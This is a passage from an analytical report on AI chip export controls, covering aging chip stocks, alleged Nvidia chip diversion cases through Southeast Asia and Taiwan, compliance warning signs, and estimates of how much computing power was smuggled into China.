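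The share of today's computing capacity that predates the rules depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year for all four years, the chips from before the rules would make up 2.6% of today's total.

The same method applies to China's early purchases. The ages below are rough averages for each sales period, and the last column uses both failure rates.

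| Chips sold to China | Number | H100e when sold | Average age | H100e still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, before October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 5 years | 39,000–52,000 |
| A800, October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 3.5 years | 27,000–34,000 |
| H800, same period | 116,423 | 116,423 | 3.5 years | 84,000–103,000 |
| Total | 435,289 | 216,961 | | 150,000–189,000 |

The surviving chips make up at most 0.5% of the world's capacity, but 7% to 9% of the roughly 2.2 million H100e in China. ChinaTalk did not subtract burnt-out chips from its count. Subtracting them for these chip models would lower the Chinese total by only 1% to 3%, much less than the uncertainty about smuggling.

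### The secondhand market

Few large owners seem to be selling their old chips yet, if Amazon's experience is typical. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily said AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. At that rate, an H100 that cost $44,000 new would sell for $4,400 to $6,600. But prices can rise where new chips are hard to get, as in China, where the price of an H200 server tripled.

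Investors and analysts disagree about how quickly companies should write off their chips. The investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated, according to Fortune (2025). Book value matters little for the denial test, since a fully written-off chip can still run a model.

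Secondhand sales make the stock harder to monitor because they can move chips from a few well-known companies to many small buyers. If an American cloud company sold 5,000 old H100s to a broker in Frankfurt, the United States would lose its authority over the owner, but its export rules would still apply to the chips. The broker would not need a license to resell them within Germany to a buyer with no Chinese parent company, and nobody would have to tell a government who the new owner was.

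### Which duties follow an old chip

US export rules do not expire when a chip gets old, and the A100 is still in the strictest class. Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Singapore bought some A100s in 2022, when it needed no license. Its duties now depend on what it does with them:

| What the company does | US license? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using them as before | No | No violation to notice |
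| Sells them to a German company in Frankfurt | No | Customs, but no US license is at stake |
| Sells them to another Singaporean company | Yes, an in-country transfer | Probably only the two companies |
| Sells them to a company in Shanghai | Yes, a reexport | Customs, if the papers are accurate |
| Rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes, a change of use | The cloud company, if it knows who the customer is |
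| Rents 3,000 of them to a criminal group with no Chinese tie | No | The cloud company, if it has reason to look |

The rental threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 2,400 A100s, so a Chinese customer can rent more than three times as many A100s as H100s before the rule applies.

Officials are most likely to catch a reexport, because the chips cross a border, but even then the records can be poor. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A sale between two companies in Johor leaves no customs record, and a change of use doesn't move the chips.

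Chips exported before the rules applied can also make later violations harder to detect. An inspector who finds an H100 in Johor can't tell from the chip whether it arrived in 2025, when a Malaysian buyer needed no license, or in 2027, when the buyer did. Similarly, an A100 in Shanghai could have been bought legally in 2021 or smuggled in 2024. The inspector would need a sales record linking the serial number to a date and a buyer, and no public register of chips provides one. The problem is smaller for new models. Nvidia began shipping its Rubin chips only recently, so a Rubin found in Malaysia next year will probably have needed a license unless its owner is American.

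### When old chips are enough

A stock of old chips is little help in training a frontier model. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, from the V100 onward, that developers no longer use for frontier training. The median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The H100 generation, released in 2022, is now about that old. In December 2025, however, it still made up most of the chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, according to IFP, an American think tank.

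The small number of these chips is a bigger obstacle than their age. All the surviving A100s, A800s and H800s in the table add up to less than a sixth of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, and many different companies own them. Tencent's president said in late 2023 that its stockpile would last for "at least a few more generations" of its AI model, DIGITIMES reported. Yet the company later agreed to rent 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Those have about as much computing power as all the A800s that Nvidia sold to China, so the stockpile met Tencent's needs only for a while.

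Old chips are much more useful to an actor with a modest, fixed need. Suppose a criminal group wants 1,000 H100e for five years and can't count on buying replacements. At the failure rates above, it would have to start with 1,200 to 1,600 H100e, or about 3,800 to 5,100 A100s. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 1,000 H100e of A100s would therefore cost about $2.2 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for B200s of the same capacity. A cloud company competing on price would struggle with that difference, but a group with no other source of chips might accept it.

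If capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, the world had only about 300,000 to 380,000 H100e four years ago, which limits how many chips of that age anyone can buy today. The 36 to 45 million H100e that exist now will be four or more years old by the end of 2030, and at the same failure rates at least two-thirds of them will still work.

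## Tracing how restricted chips were diverted through third countries

Exporters have always needed a US license to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, unlike the A100s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the rules changed. But in November 2026, reporters found evidence of Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center. Somebody must have diverted the chips, meaning they moved them to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed.

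Court documents describe several diversion routes in detail. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the details below are still allegations.

### The usual route

In most of the cases, a supplier lawfully sells servers to a company that claims it will use them itself. The supplier delivers them to a country where the buyer needs no US license, and somebody then ships them on to China. Each stage had some kind of check:

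| Stage | Existing check | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | The supplier screens the customer | No US official reviewed the sale, and the supplier relied on what the buyer said |
| Intermediary buyer | The buyer declares itself the end user | A company register can't show that the declaration is false |
| Delivery to a third country | Import and delivery records | The servers really did arrive, so the records looked correct |
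| Onward shipment | Customs checks at departure | Unmarked boxes or false descriptions hid the contents |
| Afterwards | The supplier or US officials inspect the site | In one case, inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers |

Governments also have trouble following a shipment from one stage to the next. Singapore's police knew servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia but had "no visibility beyond our borders", the country's home affairs minister explains in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Each country could enforce only its own laws, and the police needed sales documents from the United States and shipping records from Malaysia to find out whether anyone had lied about the destination.

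### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers that reporters widely believe came from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the indictment, as summarized in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023. Washington closed the A800 loophole that month.

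The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. The defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false documents so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. If so, senior colleagues as well as the customer were misleading the manufacturer's compliance staff.

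The company bought $2.5 billion of servers, but prosecutors have not said that all of them reached China. The only specific figure they give for diversion is at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. At the Aolani Cloud project's cost of $69,000 per B200, $510 million would buy about 7,400 chips (19,000 H100e), and $2.5 billion would buy about 36,000 (92,000 H100e). The true amount could be anywhere between the two.

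In August 2025 the manufacturer sent auditors to check on the servers, and they recorded 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas put in place of machines already in China. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Even a genuine count might have missed much of the hardware. If each server held eight chips, as is common, 2,107 servers at the same price would be worth about $1.2 billion, less than half the value of what the company had bought.

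The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. The day before, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. An inspector who counted the boxes and compared the serial numbers could have found everything in order, so switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have been a much better test.

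Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His written plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to November 12, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

The pleas establish Sun's guilt on those counts but don't prove the case against the others. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. Super Micro said it had a robust compliance program and was cooperating fully, according to a CNN report carried by the California broadcaster KEYT.

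In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case over a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. At eight chips per server, these would contain 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a five-part strategy for getting around customs controls.

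### Megaspeed's inventory

The Megaspeed case is harder to judge because the company had a real cloud business. It rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before November 2026. Investigators therefore have to work out which chips stayed in the data centers.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, brings together the published numbers:

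| Item | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| Imported from 2023 through November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| Found in Nvidia's audit | About 86,000 |
| Not accounted for in that audit | About 50,000 |

The figure in the last row is 37% of the imports. The 50,000 chips would equal 50,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H100s and about 126,500 if they were all Blackwells. Megaspeed has advertised both types.

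Reports differ on what went wrong with the count. Grunewald says Nvidia looked for the 50,000 chips and couldn't find them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, says the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector working from an incomplete sales list could find every chip on it and not know that others existed, so an audit should start from import records as well as the seller's list.

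Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not discuss this with Bloomberg. On the public evidence, the number of diverted chips could be anything from zero to 50,000, or higher if some of the chips in the audit were later moved.

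Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had stopped selling to the company. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that the department has allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. The chips may have come from a server maker's existing stock, but nobody has publicly explained the imports.

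Who controls Megaspeed could matter more than the missing chips, because if investigators found that it had a Chinese parent company, even the chips still in Malaysian data centers might have needed licenses. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, though a loan doesn't make Alibaba the parent company. New York Times reporters found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office and heard that most of its directors were in China.

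Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's, so they can't reliably be added to the 136,000.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, saying that its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the allegations (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11. The Commerce Department later put Megaspeed on its Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing came 17 months after US officials had inspected the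 company.

Poor cooperation between governments slowed the investigations. The American investigation began in 2024, according to the joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. Singapore began its own in February 2025 but learned of the American one only when US officials arrived for the inspection that June, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry says it has repeatedly asked for American help in getting information from Super Micro and has received little. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom is in Singapore. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary sent chips abroad.

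### Blackwell servers in Shanghai

The Shanghai evidence comes from loan documents. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered Nvidia hardware as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million), and the filings included the serial number of a GB300 rack. A second company described a GB200 server at the same data center when it borrowed 90 million yuan. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) also links the site to Megaspeed, but doesn't say that Megaspeed supplied the servers.

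One GB300 rack holds 72 chips, about 182 H100e. At the value in the Malaysian import records, a rack would be worth $3.2 million, much less than the first loan. The collateral may therefore have included more racks, or the hardware may have been worth far more in China. A rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, an ordinary load for a freight company, though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, once said these systems were too big to smuggle.

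Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). As in the other cases, the manufacturer apparently knew the route only as far as the third country.

A Shanghai government agency owned the lender in the second deal, so a state-owned firm had a written description of the banned server. Chinese financing filings also indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

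### Smaller prosecutions

Singapore has charged four people and four companies in a fraud case separate from the Megaspeed investigation. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) says that officers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that the case began with an anonymous tip and that one of the accused, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty.

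In November 2026 Singapore also brought a charge over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300. The charge concerns how the accused bought the servers and doesn't establish where they went.

In the Houston case, much of the concealment happened inside the United States. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had received more than $50 million in transfers from China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, people working for another defendant, Fanyue Gong, replaced Nvidia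 labels with labels for a fake brand, SANDKYAN. The shipping papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Buying the chips within the United States required no export license, so license checks could not catch the first sale.

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. In a separate case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over an alleged route through Thailand, as reported in NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026).

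The evidence in the main cases varies in strength:

| Case | Admitted in court | Alleged or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty to four counts | Liaw and Chang's roles; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
| Houston | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty | Charges against Gong and another man, Benlin Yuan |
| Aperia, Singapore | No guilty plea reported | Fraud and money laundering; Wei pleaded not guilty |
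| Keelung, Taiwan | No guilty plea reported | 74 servers reached China |
| Megaspeed | No charges reported by November 11 | Possible diversion; the company denies it |
| Shanghai | No court case reported | Blackwell hardware described in loan filings |

### What each hub contributes

A diversion hub is a country through which diverted chips repeatedly pass. The hubs in these cases played different roles:

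| Place | Main role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Registering buyers; transshipment | Aperia and Megaspeed |
| Malaysia | Declared destination; storage and hosting | Megaspeed's imports |
| Taiwan | Assembly; staging before delivery | Super Micro's facilities |
| Thailand | Base of a reported intermediary | OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to the Super Micro case |
| United States | First purchase; relabeling | Warehouses in the Houston case |
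| Hong Kong | Logistics and arrival | A logistics company in the Houston case |

Singapore is useful to smugglers because many foreign companies have offices there, so a Singaporean buyer with a warehouse in another country looks normal. Breaching US export rules is also not necessarily an offense in Singapore. In the Megaspeed investigation, the servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market.

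Malaysia has real data centers that need large numbers of chips, which gives a buyer a believable reason to order thousands of servers and somewhere to keep them. Until July 2025, an exporter also didn't need a Malaysian permit to re-export them.

Thailand was a less plausible destination for the servers. OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of them, which Grunewald calculates would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. As a rough check, 36,000 B200s at 2.09 kilowatts each would need about 75 megawatts before cooling. A seller could have asked which Thai data center had that much spare power.

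Taiwan is involved because of its server industry. Companies routinely ship goods from a factory to their own facilities in Taiwan, and the alleged crime in the Super Micro case happened after such a shipment. The Keelung indictment suggests that smugglers may also have used Taiwan more directly.

Smugglers look for a large legitimate trade in computers, easy company registration, no license requirement and good transport links to China. A country doesn't need all four, because smugglers can register the buyer in one country and store the servers in another. The United States now requires licenses for most chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but other countries could offer a similar combination. Assessors should therefore look at pairs of countries, especially where a new company in one orders chips for delivery to the other.

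### Warning signs

Grunewald finds that in most of the cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. The cases suggest other signs too, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's business doesn't fit the order | A realtor with no completed property deals | The company has changed its business |
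| A new company quickly gets a supplier's approval | Megaspeed, within four days of its creation | Its founders have a good record elsewhere |
| Assets grow without matching cash spending | Megaspeed's $3 billion of assets in 2024 | Supplier credit or leasing |
| The servers need more power than is available | OBON in Thailand | A data center is under construction |
| Import and sales records disagree | Megaspeed's 50,000 chips | Sales through partners, or late reporting |
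| The stated host doesn't have the servers | Two operators in the Megaspeed case | The owner has moved them |

Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports the four-day approval and says Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. According to AsiaOne, however, the legal entity dates from 2015 and was called 7Road International until March 2023. A check of the registration date alone would have missed how new the cloud business was. Megaspeed's accounts recorded only $844,555 of cash spent on investing activities in 2024, the year its assets reached $3 billion. Credit could explain the difference, but a supplier should have asked who was providing it.

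A single warning sign will mostly flag honest buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 chip buyers divert their purchases, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of diverters and 20% of honest buyers. It would flag 4 diverters and 19 honest buyers, so only 17% of those flagged would be diverters. If a second sign were equally accurate and independent of the first, both would appear in about 3.2 diverters and 3.8 honest buyers, so 46% of buyers with both signs would be diverters.

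Real warning signs are rarely so independent. A new company, for example, will often also have few staff and fast-growing assets. Electricity use helps because it comes from a different source and is harder to fake. If the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit had been real and full of B200s, they would have drawn about 35 megawatts when running. The buyer could have said the servers were still waiting to be installed, but an honest company has little reason to leave $1.2 billion of rapidly aging hardware in a warehouse for long.

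## Estimating the diversion that nobody caught

The total for the known smuggling cases could overstate the computing power actually smuggled, because courts have ruled on few of the allegations and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, since journalists and prosecutors hear mostly about schemes in which someone made a mistake, and some investigations may not have been announced.

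Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 282,000 H100e in alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. If only 40% of this compute reached China, and that portion made up 80% of all compute smuggled there, the total would be 282,000 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 141,000 H100e, half the alleged amount. If all of it reached China but made up only a quarter of the smuggled compute, the total would be 1.1 million. Epoch AI considers a total above 300,000 almost certain, although its own model gives a slightly more than 5% chance of a lower one.

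### From alleged cases to a total

The model estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain (diversion), and the other starts with chips on sale in China (resale).

Two cases dominate the diversion side. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, while ten smaller cases add roughly 30,000. Epoch AI first discounts the two large cases separately. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Using the midpoints, the calculation runs as follows:

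- Discount the two large cases: 141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e.
- Multiply by 80%, the median for how accurate the reports are: 153,000.
- Divide by 25%, the approximate median for the share of smuggling that comes to light: 612,000.

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is somewhat lower, probably because the simulation draws every input at random instead of using midpoints.

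Each H100e left after the first step adds 3.2 to the result (0.8 ÷ 0.25), so small choices about how to count the large cases matter. For example, counting $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers as 141,000 H100e implies a price of about $17,700 per H100e, roughly what Megaspeed's GB300 chips cost according to Malaysian import records. At the Aolani Cloud project's cost of $27,000 per H100e, the same servers would equal only 92,000 H100e, and the final estimate would fall by about 118,000.

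### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch AI gives the detection rate a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. Here is the same calculation at three rates, with and without the discounts for the two large cases:

| Detection rate | With the discounts (H100e) | Without them (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 612,000 | 902,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 282,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Every row uses the same cases, but the top result is eight times the bottom one, while varying the accuracy of the reports across its whole range, from 61% to 94%, changes the result by a factor of only 1.5. With the discounts applied, the top and bottom results are also close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the diversion side.

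Epoch AI based that rate partly on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected, not on data about chips. It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments that nobody stopped at the time.

This argument is sensible, but tax authorities have far more staff and records than the officials who enforce chip controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that a single US export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which suggests a lower rate. The upper end is also uncertain, since a note to Epoch AI's report gives the interval as 10% to 60%, and at 60% the result would be 255,000.

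A single rate also hides differences between large and small schemes. A company that buys $2.5 billion of servers is easier to notice than one that buys 50 chips a month. Suppose, with invented rates, that 60% of the computing power in schemes like the two large ones comes to light, but only 10% of the rest. After the discounts, the two large cases come to 129,000 H100e and the small ones to 24,000:

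129,000 ÷ 0.6 + 24,000 ÷ 0.1 = 215,000 + 240,000 = 455,000

The small schemes would then account for more than half of all smuggling, although they make up only a sixth of the known cases.

### Counting dealers in China

The resale-side estimate uses a method that Grunewald and Fist developed for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells.

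In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising such chips online and spoke to 25 of them. Some of the others might have had nothing to sell, and larger dealers might not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150. They put sales at 17 to 1,000 chips a month per dealer, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The midpoints on a ratio scale are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips, so:

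75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

The estimate depends heavily on big dealers that reporters mostly haven't found. News reports suggested that dealers sold an average of about 200 chips a year, or 14,000 for 70 dealers. Grunewald and Fist estimated much higher sales because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips.

They also modeled a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies act as fronts. Each company buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passes on at least 40% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes on a large scale in 2024, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips.

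A separate search of three Chinese websites found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Listings that stated how much stock was available averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other listings had the same average stock, the sellers had about 98,000 chips in total (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). But some listings may have been fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same stock.

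Epoch AI kept the 2024 ranges for dealers and sales and extended the method to 2025, widening the range for the number of dealers to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger sales while the H20 was banned, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

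Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to the diversion side. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is above the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 because a few very large draws raise the averages.

Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides have different sources. But the two sides share some evidence, since five of the smaller cases appear on both and some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

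### Three estimates that share their evidence

The three main estimates look fairly consistent. These are their medians in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | None | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

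The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. The resale part of Epoch AI's estimate also uses Grunewald and Fist's numbers for dealers and sales. If the typical dealer sold half as many chips as they assumed, all three estimates would be too high.

The Super Micro case also affects two of these estimates. The indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. In Epoch AI's database, the case accounts for half of the alleged total.

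The estimates differ partly because of their assumptions about the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or equivalent chips, but Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. With their mix, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Epoch AI's estimate has only 23% more chips than ChinaTalk's but 47% more computing power, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

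People can lose track of the units when they repeat these figures. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e or Epoch AI's median of 466,000 physical chips, which Epoch converts to about 660,000 H100e.

For the count of chips in China, using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's would add about 210,000 H100e, or almost 10%.

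### Comparing two countries' trade records

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. A correctly declared shipment of servers from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. A smuggler has reason to mislabel the servers when they leave Malaysia, but less reason to do so when they arrive, because selling these chips in China is legal. Smuggling could therefore make China's recorded imports from Malaysia higher than Malaysia's recorded exports to China.

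The gap that Juniewicz found for 2024 and 2025, between China's $3.8 billion and Malaysia's $0.6 billion, fits this pattern. If the missing $3.2 billion were all Blackwell servers, it would amount to 46,000 chips at the Aolani project's cost per chip, or 71,000 at the price in the Malaysian import records. That would be about 117,000 to 180,000 H100e from a single country, or roughly 18% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

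The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. This could explain much of the gap, so an assessor should check whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are unusually high.

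Malaysia may also leave out goods that pass through a free trade zone without formally entering the country. The 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026 were in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Those servers were falsely described, but correctly described goods can pass through the same zone.

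Customs codes are another problem. Nvidia uses one code for complete systems and another for chips and graphics cards, so an exporter and an importer could file the same shipment differently. Tom's Hardware notes that the codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Some of the $3.8 billion may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. Freight costs and shipments that arrive in the following year also create gaps, but probably much smaller ones.

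The method can also miss smuggling. A smuggler who gives the same false description at both ends leaves no gap in the server figures, and chips that travel through Thailand don't appear in Malaysian data. Searching for individual shipments finds even less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

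Customs records also allow a rough check on the overall estimate. Epoch AI estimated China's share of the world's AI compute at 10%, including chips made there. If that share also held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Legal imports and Chinese chips account for about 1.37 million of those, leaving roughly 630,000, which is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. But if China's share were one percentage point higher or lower, the remainder would change by 200,000.

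### Nvidia's denials

Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia as saying that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". According to Grunewald, Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia argues that illicit trade would burden its business.

One reason to doubt that smuggling happens on a large scale is that AI servers need repairs and technical support. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could. This may make the chips less useful for training a large model, but it matters less to a buyer with a few dozen servers.

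After the guilty pleas and the Shanghai loan filings, the claim that there is no evidence of diversion is no longer tenable. China's market for smuggled chips also seems to have been well supplied, since Grunewald and Fist found that buyers in 2024 typically waited weeks rather than months. Nvidia's inspections can fail to catch diversion. In one reported case, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data center so that inspectors would see the chips there before the chips went to China.

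This evidence shows that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but it can't distinguish 300,000 smuggled H100e from 1.5 million. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but this is even weaker evidence of smuggling because the developers could have rented those chips abroad.

### Estimates for 2026

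The newest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 2.09 kilowatts per B200, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 718,000 chips, or 1.8 million H100e. If the chips were all H100s using 1.4 kilowatts each, the total would be about 1.1 million H100e. Either total would be well above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, but the SemiAnalysis figure includes later shipments and could include chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the rules changed.

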